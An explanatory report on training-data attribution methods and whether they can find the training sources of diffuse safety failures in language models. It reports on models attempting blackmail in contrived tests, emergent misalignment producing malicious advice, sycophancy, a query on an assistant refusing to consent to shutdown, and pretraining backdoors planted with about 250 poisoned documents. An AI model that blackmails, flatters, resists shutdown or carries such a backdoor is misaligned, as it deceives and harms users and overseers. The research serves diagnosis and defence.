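# Can training-data attribution locate the sources of diffuse safety failures in frontier AI models?

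## What is training-data attribution, and what makes a safety failure diffuse?

Training-data attribution is a family of methods for estimating how a machine-learning model's behaviour would change if its developers removed, reweighted or replaced particular training examples. Researchers have tested these methods mostly on facts, as Yu, Wang and colleagues observe in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026), for example by trying to find the documents that taught a model where Marie Curie was born. Safety researchers have a harder problem. They want to know which training data made a language model flatter its users, give dangerous advice or attempt blackmail in a test, and what to change. Some unsafe behaviour comes from a small batch of bad documents, but some seems to come from thousands of examples that each contribute a little and look harmless on their own. It is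 not clear that attribution can find the sources of these diffuse failures.

### How developers train a frontier model

A language model is a very large set of numerical weights, which training adjusts step by step. The companies that build frontier models (the most capable at any given time) mostly keep their training data private, so the clearest account of training comes from an open model. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes every stage of training for a model family from the Allen Institute for AI, which released the data along with the weights.

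Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most text, in Olmo's case up to 5.9 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words) from web pages, academic PDFs and code repositories. A training example at this stage is a stretch of a document, and the model learns to predict each next token. Mid-training then adds 100 billion tokens of denser material: maths and code problems, question-and-answer text, instructions and some worked reasoning. Finally, a short stage trains the model on long documents so that it can handle long inputs. The result is a base model, which can continue a text but does not yet behave much like an assistant.

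Post-training turns a pretrained model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), each example is a prompt and a response to imitate, often written by another model. Olmo's SFT responses came from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, according to Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail?*. In preference training, each example is a prompt with a better and a worse response, and training pushes the model towards the better one. Olmo's developers used direct preference optimization (DPO) for this stage. In reinforcement learning, the last stage, developers supply prompts and a way of scoring answers, the model writes its own responses, and training reinforces the ones that score well.

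It is clear what removing a training example means when the example is a web page, but less clear in reinforcement learning. The text that shapes the weights in that stage is generated during training, and it would have been different if the earlier data had been different.

How much this uncertainty matters depends on which stage of training produces safety-relevant behaviour. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* compares the production versions of two Gemini models with versions that went through only pretraining and supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and finds very similar scores on safety tests. For Gemini, the search for sources can therefore mostly exclude reinforcement learning. The paper does not extend its finding to other model families or to future Gemini models.

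### The counterfactual

Attribution rests on a "what if" question. Write D for all the training data, S for some subset of it, and φ for a measured behaviour, say the share of test runs in which the model attempts blackmail. The effect of S is

Δ(S) = φ(model trained on D) − φ(model trained on D without S).

If the full model attempts blackmail in 40% of runs and a model retrained without S does so in 25%, then S accounts for 15 percentage points. A negative value means that S reduced the behaviour.

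The starting weights and the order of the data are random, so two training runs on identical data produce somewhat different models, and Δ only makes sense as an average over several runs. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) trains twelve models for every deletion it tests. This is feasible for a brief fine-tuning of a small model but impractical for a whole training run. Ettinger and colleagues put the cost of training their 32-billion-parameter model at about $2.75 million (56 days on 1,024 GPUs), and one exact value of Δ(S) would take at least one more run of that kind. Attribution methods therefore estimate Δ without retraining. The best-known ones, influence functions, use gradients (the direction in which each example pushes the weights) to approximate the effect of slightly changing how much one example counts in training.

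The effects of individual examples also may not add up to their combined effect. If either of two documents is enough to teach a model a bad habit, deleting only one has no effect, but deleting both removes the habit. With thousands of interchangeable documents, a method that scores examples one at a time could accurately give every example a score near zero.

### Resemblance, cause and remedy

Someone who asks where an output came from may want text that resembles it, text that caused it, or a change to the data that would get rid of it. People often treat these as the same thing.

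*Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (2023) distinguishes "corroborative" attribution, which looks for documents that support an output, from "contributive" attribution, which looks for the output's causes. Finding text that supports or resembles an output is a search problem that hardly depends on the model, since the same documents would serve just as well if a different model had produced the same sentence. The difference between the two kinds of attribution is clearest when a model gets something wrong. *ContextCite* (2024), which studies sources in the prompt rather than training data, gives the example of a model that misreads a source. A search for support can find nothing, because no source supports the resulting claim, but a search for causes leads to the misread passage.

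Attribution methods are meant to identify causes, but resemblance can mislead them. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on invented facts, so that only documents they had written could have taught it the answers. They then added decoys that copied the format of the test questions but contained nothing relevant. TRAK, a widely used gradient method, had recovered about 90% of the right documents when each fact had one document and there were no decoys. With decoys, it recovered almost none. A plain keyword search did well throughout because the invented names worked as keywords. Good fact-tracing scores may therefore not carry over to safety failures such as a tendency to flatter, which has no name in the text for a search to match.

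Some of the evidence on facts is positive. In one test in *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark for attribution methods, the training data contained planted errors, such as an Italian cheese described as Canadian. The researchers deleted the ten highest-ranked examples for each affected item and retrained the model. The rate of false answers fell further when attribution methods chose the examples than when simpler baselines did. So the methods can find causes when a specific error has specific sources.

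A developer can fix an unwanted behaviour without knowing its cause. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) took a model that had become broadly malicious after training on insecure code and fine-tuned it further on harmless examples. About 200 of these examples completely suppressed the malicious behaviour, although they had not caused it and the insecure code was still part of the model's training history. Identifying the cause also does not always provide a fix. Google DeepMind found sets of prompts where replacing the responses removed an unwanted behaviour but deleting the prompts did not.

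### Concentrated causes and diffuse failures

The clearest example of a concentrated cause is a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger phrase. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025), a collaboration between the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, measured how many planted documents are needed to create one. The researchers pretrained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens. An attack succeeded if the finished model wrote normally until it met the trigger and produced gibberish afterwards.

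The attack worked at every model size with 250 such documents but failed with 100, although the largest models were trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training tokens. The researchers did not test whether the backdoor would survive realistic post-training. Further training on clean text slowly weakened a related backdoor that made a model switch from English to German.

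This backdoor is close to an ideal target for attribution. The link between trigger and gibberish exists only in the planted documents, so a set S of those 250 documents has a large Δ and practically every other set of that size has none. Even so, the investigator has to find most of the planted documents. The attack also worked with 500 documents, and if the counts carry over, tracing and deleting half of them would leave the backdoor in place.

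A diffuse failure has no such set. Google DeepMind studied one example, blackmail, in a scenario the team calls highly contrived. The researchers took 10,000 prompts from Olmo's SFT data and trained the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on them, using either Olmo's original responses or new ones from the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro. Training on Gemini's responses passed on the blackmail behaviour, while training on Olmo's did not. But when the team started from Olmo's responses and substituted Gemini's for chosen groups of prompts, almost every group affected the blackmail rate. One group was just 89 prompts from a safety dataset where one of the two models had refused to answer, and a reviewer would be unlikely to look for the origins of blackmail in refusals. The team thinks many different subsets of Gemini's data can each cause the behaviour, and that attribution is poorly suited to this situation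 because removing a few examples changes nothing when any large enough remainder is sufficient. These results are informal, and the blackmail numbers were noisier than the others in the study, but the structure is the same as in the two-document example above, with many more examples.

Sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, is also hard to trace to training data because most attribution methods look for the causes of one particular output. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Concept Influence* that there are endless ways to be sycophantic and no single reply captures the trait. A method that starts from one reply tends to return training examples with similar wording. Broad traits are also hard to remove. For *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026), researchers planted undesirable traits in preference data and tried several ways of cancelling them. Filtering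 out individual tokens was less reliable when the trait was broad and diffuse, and methods that altered the training signal worked better.

### Emergent misalignment, the usual test case

Many of the experiments on attribution and safety use emergent misalignment, which is broad harmful behaviour that appears after a model is fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, paired with answers that contained security vulnerabilities. The resulting model gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code.

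Wang and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the effect and extended it to bad advice on health, law, car maintenance and several other subjects. When a user asked for ways to make money quickly, a model trained on wrong car advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Correct advice on the same subjects had no such effect, so fine-tuning alone does not cause it. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong advice, which makes the harmful data harder to find by reading it. The effect also appeared in reinforcement learning, where the only signal was a grader that rewarded wrong answers. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes the effect as broad but uneven across test questions.

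The bad examples are highly redundant. Paulo and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model on 5,900 pieces of bad career advice, after which about 45% of its answers to the test questions were misaligned. Deleting a random 20% of the examples barely changed that rate. Training on only a random 5%, roughly 300 examples, produced the same rate or a slightly higher one.

This makes emergent misalignment a convenient but somewhat unusual test bed. The experiments are easy to repeat, and the effect is large. The cause is diffuse within the bad dataset, since nearly any few hundred of its examples can produce the misalignment. But the experimenters know in advance which dataset is bad, and in some tests, such as those of Kowal and colleagues, half of the fine-tuning data is bad. Investigators of a frontier model have neither advantage. The cause may also partly predate fine-tuning. Wang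 and colleagues found a pattern of internal activity they call a "toxic persona", and they suspect that the bad advice activates something the model had already learned. If so, deleting the advice would prevent the misalignment, but part of the cause would still be in the pretraining text.

### What researchers want from attribution, and why others doubt it

The most basic hope for training-data attribution is that it can diagnose why a model fails. Jinesis AI Lab and EuroSafeAI, two groups that work with influence functions, want to know whether a model that repeats revisionist history learned it from state propaganda or euphemistic press coverage, or made it up because it had too little data. Each cause would call for a different response. The groups also want to audit benchmark scores by checking whether a suspiciously good answer traces back to a leaked copy of the test.

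Filtering training data removes the source of a behaviour. Training a model to refuse only suppresses the behaviour and leaves the underlying capability in place, so a little adversarial fine-tuning can bring the behaviour back. Ordinary filters select text by its content, but *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) examines a case where the content doesn't reveal the problem. Attribution scores each example by its estimated effect on the model, so in principle it could flag data that reads as harmless. Where deleting data does not help, a developer might use the same scores to decide which responses to rewrite.

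Sceptics have several replies:

- Scoring every document in a frontier-scale corpus takes a great deal of computation, and retraining to check the scores takes far more.
- Outsiders cannot trace anything to data they have never seen, and Jinesis AI Lab and EuroSafeAI note that most open-weight models, DeepSeek and Llama among them, come without their training data.
- The estimates are noisy, and researchers disagree about how well they predict what retraining would do.
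- If any large enough part of the data produces the behaviour, no small set is responsible and a ranking of single examples has little to report.
- A model passes through several stages of training, so a score from one stage may miss a cause in another or credit an effect that later training has since changed.
- People can game the result, either by planting data that misleads the trace or, a risk that *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) raises, by picking whichever attribution method supports the claim they already wanted to make.

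## How do attribution methods work, and what would they cost on a frontier model?

Most attribution methods derive from the influence function, a statistical tool from the 1970s that Koh and Liang applied to deep learning in 2017. It combines a gradient for the behaviour, a gradient for a training example, and a matrix that describes how sharply the training loss curves. The calculation is easy for one example in a small model, but a frontier model has billions of training examples and perhaps hundreds of billions of weights. Practical methods therefore leave out parts of the calculation, and they differ mainly in which parts they leave out.

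### The influence function, step by step

Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, set out the derivation for language models. Training looks for the weights θ that minimise the average loss over N examples,

J(θ) = (1/N) Σ L(zᵢ, θ),

where L(zᵢ, θ) measures how badly the model predicts example zᵢ. Suppose training has found the minimum, θ\*. Now give one example z a little extra weight ε, so that training minimises J(θ) + ε L(z, θ) instead. The minimum moves to a new point, θ\*(ε). The gradient at a minimum is zero, so

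∇J(θ\*(ε)) + ε ∇L(z, θ\*(ε)) = 0.

Differentiating with respect to ε and then setting ε to zero gives H · dθ\*/dε + ∇L(z, θ\*) = 0. Here H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of J. Solving for the movement of the weights gives

dθ\*/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ\*).

The investigator wants to know about a behaviour φ rather than about weights, and the chain rule converts one into the other:

dφ/dε = −∇φ(θ\*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ\*).

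Deleting z amounts to setting ε = −1/N. The effect of a single example, Δ({z}) in the notation introduced earlier, is therefore roughly

Δ({z}) ≈ −(1/N) ∇φᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. Training on an example pushes the weights against its gradient ∇L(z), which is why the formula has a minus sign. The inverse curvature H⁻¹ converts that push into a change in the weights. The change is small in directions where the loss curves sharply, because moving the weights that way would quickly raise the loss on the other examples, and large where the loss is flat. The query gradient ∇φ then gives the effect of that change on the behaviour. Researchers call an example with a positive score a proponent, because the method estimates that it promotes the behaviour.

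For example, suppose a model with a single weight θ is trained on three numbers, 1, 2 and 6, with loss ½(θ − z)². The best weight is their average, 3. H is 1, and the gradient for the example 6 is 3 − 6 = −3. If the behaviour φ is the value of θ, the formula estimates this example's effect as −(1/3) × 1 × (−3) = 1. Retraining without the example lowers θ from 3 to 1.5, so the true effect is 1.5. The estimate is too low because the formula is meant for small changes, and removing a third of the data is a large one. With 1,000 numbers, the estimate would be off by 0.1%.

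The investigator has to express the behaviour as a quantity that has a gradient. Grosse and colleagues used the log-probability of a particular response, such as an AI assistant refusing to consent to being shut down. This doesn't work well for a trait like sycophancy, which no single response captures. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source attribution library with a way round this problem. The investigator samples many responses to a prompt and has a language model grade each one for the trait. A method from reinforcement learning then gives the query gradient, which is the direction of change in the model's weights that would make high-scoring responses more likely.

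The derivation also assumes that training reached a unique minimum, which is false for language models. Developers stop before the loss reaches its lowest point, and many different settings of the weights fit the data about equally well, in which case H may have no inverse. Grosse and colleagues therefore replace H with the Gauss-Newton Hessian, a related matrix that never has negative curvature, and add a small constant, the damping term, to its diagonal. These changes make the calculation possible, but the formula now approximates a different quantity, the effect of training the finished model slightly more on one example, with a penalty for changing its other outputs or moving its weights far. Grosse and colleagues expect it to miss large reorganisations during training, such as the formation of complex circuits.

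### What the large-scale methods change

The first obstacle is the size of the curvature matrix, which would have 10²² entries for a model with 100 billion parameters. Earlier researchers avoided writing it out by solving for H⁻¹∇φ iteratively, but this could take thousands of steps per query, each requiring at least as much computation as a gradient. According to Grosse and colleagues, the largest model anyone had applied influence functions to before 2023 was an image model with 300 million parameters.

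They had much more success with EK-FAC, an approximation that ignores most of the matrix. It treats the network's layers as independent, which leaves one block per layer. Within a layer, each token's gradient is the product of two vectors, the layer's input activations and the error signal that comes back from its output. EK-FAC starts by assuming that these are statistically independent, so two much smaller matrices can replace the block. For a layer with 10,000 inputs and 10,000 outputs, the full block has 10¹⁶ entries and the two small matrices have 10⁸ each. The method then finds the principal directions of the small matrices and measures how much real gradients vary along each combined direction, which corrects part of the error from the independence assumption. Inverting the result only requires dividing by those measured variances plus the damping term.

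The fitting takes a lot of computation, but an investigator only does it once per model. It also takes a lot of memory. For a layer with four times as many outputs as inputs, EK-FAC's matrices are 5.25 times the size of the layer's weights. Grosse and colleagues reduced the work by scoring only the multilayer-perceptron layers, which hold most of a language model's parameters, and applied the method to a model with 52 billion parameters.

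The remaining problem was the training gradients. A full gradient for one text sequence contains one number per model weight, which takes 200 gigabytes for 100 billion weights at two bytes per number. Gradient projection multiplies the gradient by a fixed random matrix to produce a short vector, often called a sketch. The final score requires only a dot product, and random projections roughly preserve dot products.

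*What is Your Data Worth to GPT?* (2024) introduced LoGra, a projection algorithm, with the aim of crediting or paying the people whose data trained a model. *DATTRI-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes this style of projection in detail. A layer's gradient is built from two vectors per token, so the software can shrink each vector before multiplying them and never has to form the full gradient. For a layer with 8,192 inputs and 8,192 outputs, cutting both vectors to 64 numbers reduces the gradient from 67 million numbers to 64 × 64 = 4,096.

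*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) applied projection to a whole pretraining corpus, using a method called TrackStar. The researchers trained models of up to 8 billion parameters on English C4, a web corpus of 160 billion tokens in 365 million passages. They built an index of the passages' projected gradients, estimated the curvature in a single pass, and compared every query with every passage, without first filtering them by keyword search.

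All of these methods look at the finished model. TracIn follows the training run instead, through checkpoints (copies of the weights that developers save along the way). A training step on example z moves the weights by −η∇L(z), where η is the learning rate, and this changes the behaviour by about −η ∇φᵀ∇L(z). TracIn adds up that quantity over the saved checkpoints c:

TracIn(z) = −Σ η_c ∇φ(θ_c)ᵀ ∇L(z, θ_c).

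This method doesn't require approximating a curvature matrix, but it computes gradients afresh at each checkpoint, so ten checkpoints take about ten times as much compute as one. It also has to estimate what happened between checkpoints. Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, tested this kind of estimate for a related score, which measures how far an example moved the weights towards their final values. On a small model, where they could compare the checkpoint estimate with the exact value, the correlation was 0.62 early in training, when the model was changing quickly, and 0.95 late in training.

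More thorough methods work backwards through the training run. MAGIC differentiates through every step, and SOURCE approximates this by dividing the run into a few segments. In tests by Quirke and colleagues on a small model, MAGIC predicted the results of retraining far better than EK-FAC or TrackStar, but it also needs much more time and memory. Liu and colleagues scored 512 short sequences against 64 queries on a GPU with 183 gigabytes of memory. MAGIC took 21 minutes on the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 and ran out of memory on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. SOURCE took almost eight hours on that larger model, while a compressed version of EK-FAC took 50 seconds.

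Datamodels dispense with gradients. The researcher trains many models, each on a random subset of the data, and records the behaviour of each one. A regression then finds the weight for each example that best predicts the behaviour from the list of examples in the subset. If y holds the measured changes in behaviour, M is a table of zeros and ones recording which examples belonged to which subset, and w holds the unknown contributions, the problem is to solve

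y ≈ M w.

The great strength of this approach is that its measurements come from real retraining, but each row of M requires a training run. In *STRIDE*, Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues (2026) replace these runs with simulations. For each subset, they train a small correction to a frozen model's outputs that improves its predictions on that subset and leaves its other predictions unchanged. They report that this is more than twelve times faster than the strongest competing methods on pretraining data, and more accurate.

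STRIDE uses far fewer subsets than examples, so many different answers fit the measurements. It picks one by assuming that only a few examples matter. Its largest setting has 11.4 million examples and 1,000 subsets. In theory, the number of subsets needed is proportional to k log(n/k), where n is the number of examples and k is the number that matter. This expression is about 617 for k = 50 and about 70,000 for k = 10,000. Dagli and colleagues find that influence on individual predictions is concentrated enough for the assumption to hold in their data, but by definition it may not hold for a diffuse failure. Grosse and colleagues also found a heavy-tailed distribution, with some sequences much more influential than others, but the total influence was spread over many sequences.

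### The largest published runs

Records from different years are hard to compare because a run can be large in several ways. A project might use a large model but score very little text, or the reverse.

| Source | Largest model | Text scored |
|---|---|---|
| Grosse and colleagues, 2023 | 52 billion parameters | A fraction of the pretraining corpus |
| *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, 2024 | 8 billion | 365 million passages (160 billion tokens) |
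| Nishida and colleagues, 2026 | 12 billion | About 1,000 sequences per checkpoint interval, sampled from 300 billion tokens |
| Dagli and colleagues, 2026 | 1.38 billion | 11.4 million examples |
| Quirke and colleagues, 2026 | 7 billion | 130 million tokens of fine-tuning data |
| Liu and colleagues, 2026 | 110 billion | 512 sequences of 512 tokens, as a speed test |

The 2026 test used a 110-billion-parameter model, more than twice the size of the former record, the 52-billion-parameter model from 2023. However, the 2026 test covered only about 260,000 tokens and was not used to investigate any behaviour. The 2024 TrackStar run is still the only one in the table to score a corpus of more than 100 billion tokens in full. Companies may have done more in private.

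### The cost for a frontier model

Consider a hypothetical model with 100 billion active parameters (the ones that take part in processing each token) and 15 trillion tokens of pretraining data. Running one token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working backwards to the gradients takes about four more. Gradients for the whole corpus therefore need

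6 × (100 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 9 × 10²⁴ operations.

This takes as much compute as one pretraining run, since pretraining consists mostly of computing the same gradients. By the same formula, it takes about 1,200 times as much compute as one pass over TrackStar's corpus with its largest model.

Liu and colleagues timed several attribution libraries on four H200 GPUs, including Bergson and their own dattri-LLM. The table shows how many 512-token sequences each library scored per second. GradDot is the simplest gradient method, a dot product of gradients with no curvature matrix.

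| Method and model size | dattri-LLM | Bergson |
|---|---|---|
| GradDot, 0.5 billion parameters | 613 | 68.8 |
| GradDot, 110 billion | 6.9 | 4.9 |
| EK-FAC, 0.5 billion | 337 | 2.9 |
| EK-FAC, 7 billion | 83.9 | 0.5 |
| EK-FAC, 110 billion | 5.6 | out of memory |

dattri-LLM's own developers ran this comparison. The EK-FAC rows are not exactly comparable, because Bergson used full-size curvature matrices and dattri-LLM used compressed ones. The GradDot gap at 110 billion parameters is modest.

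The hypothetical corpus contains about 29 billion sequences of 512 tokens. At 5.6 sequences per second on four GPUs, scoring them all would take about 5.8 million GPU-hours, or 24 days on 10,000 GPUs. Olmo's training budget works out at roughly $2 per GPU-hour, and at that rate the scoring would cost about $12 million. This estimate is accurate only to within an order of magnitude, because it extrapolates from 512 sequences to 29 billion and the timings include one-off work such as fitting the curvature. It does agree reasonably well with the operation count.

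Storage adds to this. Suppose an investigator keeps a sketch of 65,536 numbers, at two bytes each, for every 2,048-token sequence. There are about 7.3 billion such sequences, so the index takes up

7.3 × 10⁹ × 65,536 × 2 bytes ≈ 0.96 × 10¹⁵ bytes,

or about one petabyte. Storing the gradients uncompressed would take about 1.5 million petabytes. The size of the sketch matters a great deal: the setting in Liu and colleagues' speed test, with 4,096 numbers for each of 560 layers, would need about 34 petabytes for the same corpus.

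A company that has just paid for a pretraining run could afford a second bill of this size, although it would need a good reason. The expense recurs because each new model needs a new index, and checking the scores by retraining costs at least another full run each time. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, argue that any claim for attribution should count the costs of indexing, scoring, trial retraining and human inspection. They propose then comparing attribution with cheaper data-selection methods given the same total budget.

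### Cheaper options, and what each gives up

In 2023 Grosse and colleagues worried that searching the whole corpus would take as much compute as pretraining for every query. Engineers have largely solved this problem. Grosse and colleagues found that they could compress query gradients heavily with negligible error and hold hundreds of them in memory, so that one pass over the training data served all the queries. With a stored index, the investigator also doesn't need to know the queries in advance. Answering a new query from a one-petabyte index requires only computing the query's gradient and comparing it with the index. The comparison takes about 10¹⁵ operations, around a ten-billionth of the compute used to build the index. Reading the index takes longer than the arithmetic, but still under three hours at 100 gigabytes per second.

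Quirke and colleagues support both approaches in their Bergson software. They recommend a stored index when there are many queries and streaming when storage is limited. When streaming, the software computes each training gradient, scores it against a fixed set of queries and discards it. Compressing the gradients for the index loses information, and further training makes the index out of date because it describes only one set of weights.

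A developer could also collect the sketches while the model trains. The library from Liu and colleagues can save gradients during an ordinary training run, which avoids the second pass. But the developer would have to decide to do this before knowing what will go wrong. The saved gradients would also come from the model at the time it trained on each example, which suits TracIn but not a method that needs gradients from the finished model.

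Pre-filtering reduces the number of candidates. In some experiments, Grosse and colleagues first ran a keyword search and computed gradients only for the 10,000 sequences that shared the most distinctive words with the query. They warn that this biases the results. For example, when they ran their shutdown query on unfiltered text with the 52-billion-parameter model, the top result was a science fiction passage in which a spaceship's computer, Hal, pleads with the crew to stay. Another result described a man trying to survive in a desert. These passages share a theme with the query but few words, so a keyword filter could easily discard them. Yu and colleagues note that keyword search beats gradient methods on some benchmarks and loses to them on others. It is less promising for diffuse failures, since a search based on blackmail would be unlikely to return the refusals that contributed to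 it in Google DeepMind's experiments.

Random sampling avoids that bias but leaves most of the corpus unexamined. *Under the Influence* (2026), a controlled study of influence functions on small models, acknowledges that unsampled data could have changed its results. How much this matters depends on how much of the corpus contributes to the behaviour. In a 1% sample of a corpus with 250 poisoned documents, an investigator would expect to find two or three of them, too few to remove the backdoor and easy to overlook. But if a tenth of a corpus contributes to a behaviour, a sample of 100,000 sequences would include about 10,000 contributors. That may be enough to identify the kind of text responsible, provided the scores can distinguish it from the rest. Sampling therefore suits diffuse causes better than concentrated ones, as long as the investigator wants to identify categories of text rather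 than individual documents.

Nishida and colleagues used it this way on samples amounting to about 0.1% of the training sequences, yet they found a consistent pattern across models of different sizes. Literature aligned more closely with the path to the final weights early in training, and science and technology text aligned more closely later. Their score measures progress towards the final weights rather than any particular behaviour, so a safety investigation would need to replace it with a behavioural query.

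Another way to save money is to run the attribution on a small proxy model trained on the same data. At the measured speeds, running EK-FAC over the hypothetical corpus with a half-billion-parameter model would take about 97,000 GPU-hours, a sixtieth of what the 110-billion-parameter model would require. Matlin and colleagues describe an encouraging experiment on toxic language, in which Coalson and colleagues ran EK-FAC on a 160-million-parameter model trained on a billion tokens of web text. Removing the highest-scoring 10% of documents cut toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half of the documents cut it by a third but made the model noticeably worse at predicting text.

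The experimenters then scored individual tokens instead of documents. They corrected for common words that inflated the scores, and suppressed clusters of high-scoring tokens during pretraining. Toxicity fell by a factor of four to ten, and the tokens chosen with the small model also worked for models of up to a billion parameters. Matlin and colleagues point out that these results all come from one corpus. Nobody has shown that the pattern holds for new text, or that the method beats a cheap toxicity classifier once the cost of attribution is included.

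A step from 160 million to one billion parameters is also small compared with the step to a frontier model. Grosse and colleagues also ran the shutdown query on an 810-million-parameter model, and its top 20 sequences shared short strings of words with the query but had little or nothing to do with its meaning. The abstract matches appeared only in the larger model. So a small proxy may point to different sources from those that influenced the larger model. It may also not show the behaviour at all, and investigators have little to trace if the proxy never attempts blackmail. Proxies look most useful for simple, common failures that small and large models share.

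The last option is to score only the post-training data. Suppose a developer has a million post-training responses of 2,048 tokens each. At 5.6 sequences of 512 tokens per second, scoring them with a 110-billion-parameter model would take about 800 GPU-hours, or $1,600. At that price, a developer could repeat the analysis for every new version of a model. More accurate methods also become feasible. Quirke and colleagues used MAGIC on a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on 130 million tokens, and traced its biosecurity knowledge to individual tokens. They reduced the computation by training only a LoRA adapter, a small set of additional weights, and computing gradients for those weights alone. An investigator who controls the training can do this, but would be studying an adapter rather than the full fine-tuning that a developer may have used.

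Scoring only post-training data misses anything the model learned earlier. That may be acceptable for Gemini, because Google DeepMind found that supervised fine-tuning largely determines its safety properties. It is less acceptable for emergent misalignment if fine-tuning activates a persona already created in pretraining, as Wang and colleagues suspect.

### Who can run attribution on a closed model?

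Falling computing costs do little for people outside the company that developed the model, because scoring a training example requires its text and a model from which to compute gradients. The developer of a closed model has both and can share them with an auditor. Researchers elsewhere can use fully open models such as Olmo, whose data and weights anyone can download.

Models with open weights and private data fall between these extremes. Quirke and colleagues note that the developers of Llama and Qwen release only the final checkpoint, so outsiders can use MAGIC or SOURCE only on their own fine-tuning runs. Influence functions are more flexible because their derivation applies to adding an example as well as removing one. An outsider can take any document, compute its gradient on the open weights, and estimate how the model would change with a little more training on it. They would have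 to compute the curvature matrix from substitute text because the training data is private. A high score would mean that documents like this one can promote the behaviour, but it would not show that the developer used the document, so the score alone cannot identify the historical cause.

*Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) studies attribution when the model's weights are also closed. It considers three kinds of outsiders: those who know the model's general architecture, those who can only query it, and those who know almost nothing about it. The main strategy is to train a proxy model on the same dataset and compute the attribution scores on it. Outsiders who can query the target model can also train the proxy to imitate its answers.

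The proxy approximated the target's scores well when both models were from the same architecture family, even if they differed in size. It failed when the families differed, even when the proxy imitated the target's answers. This requirement is fairly easy to meet for language models because nearly all of them are transformers. Zhang and colleagues also found that untrained models give somewhat informative scores. Using them would save a great deal of computation, but the finding suggests that the scores partly measure resemblance between pieces of text, which an investigator can detect without knowing what the model learned.

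The outsider needs the full training dataset to do any of this. Zhang and colleagues consider this a reasonable assumption because developers often disclose training sets, and customers who fine-tune a commercial model supply the data themselves. A company that fine-tunes a closed model on its own data and gets a badly behaved assistant can indeed investigate that data with a proxy, but the training sets of most frontier models are not disclosed. Without the data, outsiders can attempt membership inference, which tries to determine whether a given document was in the training set. Zhang and colleagues treat this as a separate problem, and even a successful result does not show what effect the document had on the model.

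Zhang and colleagues also expect legislation to make training data more transparent. The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires providers of general-purpose models to publish detailed summaries of their training data, and two US bills proposed that companies notify government bodies about their data sources. Such summaries can help an outsider assemble a roughly similar corpus for a proxy model, or see that a developer used a certain kind of source. But attribution needs the exact text of each example, which summaries don't provide. They are especially inadequate for post-training data, where two datasets can share the same prompts and differ only in which model wrote the responses. In Google DeepMind's blackmail experiment, that difference determined whether the behaviour appeared, and an outsider would need the responses to trace it.

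## Do the estimates predict what happens when the model is retrained?

A developer who spends $12 million scoring a frontier corpus needs the scores to predict what retraining would do. Researchers can check this directly on small models, where the correlation between predicted and measured effects ranges from about zero to above 0.99, depending on the method, the model and the kind of retraining.

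### How researchers check the scores

The most direct check is leave-one-out retraining. The researcher deletes one example, retrains the model, compares the change in behaviour with the example's score, and repeats this for other examples. But a single example rarely changes a model much, and random variation between training runs can easily hide its effect. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2020) found that on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, even the effects measured by retraining were noisy, so there was no reliable answer to compare the estimates with.

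The linear datamodeling score (LDS) is based on larger deletions. The researcher draws random subsets of the training data, retrains the model without each subset in turn and records the change in behaviour. The predicted change is the sum of the deleted examples' attribution scores. The LDS is the Spearman correlation between the predicted and measured changes, which compares only their order. It is 1 if the two orders match exactly and about 0 if they are unrelated.

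Suppose a method gives documents A, B, C and D scores of 5, 3, 1 and 0, meaning that deleting A should lower the blackmail rate by five percentage points, and so on. Five retraining runs each leave out two documents:

| Left out | Predicted drop | Measured drop | Predicted rank | Measured rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 8 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| A and C | 6 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| A and D | 5 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
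| B and C | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| B and D | 3 | 1 | 5 | 5 |

The ranks differ by one in four of the five rows, so the squared differences add up to 4 and

LDS = 1 − (6 × 4) / (5 × (5² − 1)) = 0.8.

Real tests use up to several hundred runs and average the result over many queries.

The method in this example gets a good LDS even though it predicts a total drop of 26 points across the five runs and the real total is 15. This is a weakness of the LDS for safety work, since a developer wants to know whether a deletion will take the blackmail rate from 40% to 35% or to 5%. Real methods also get the size of the effect wrong. In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) had to rescale predictions from TRAK and EK-FAC to fit them on the same graph as real retraining results, because the predictions were not of the right order of magnitude.

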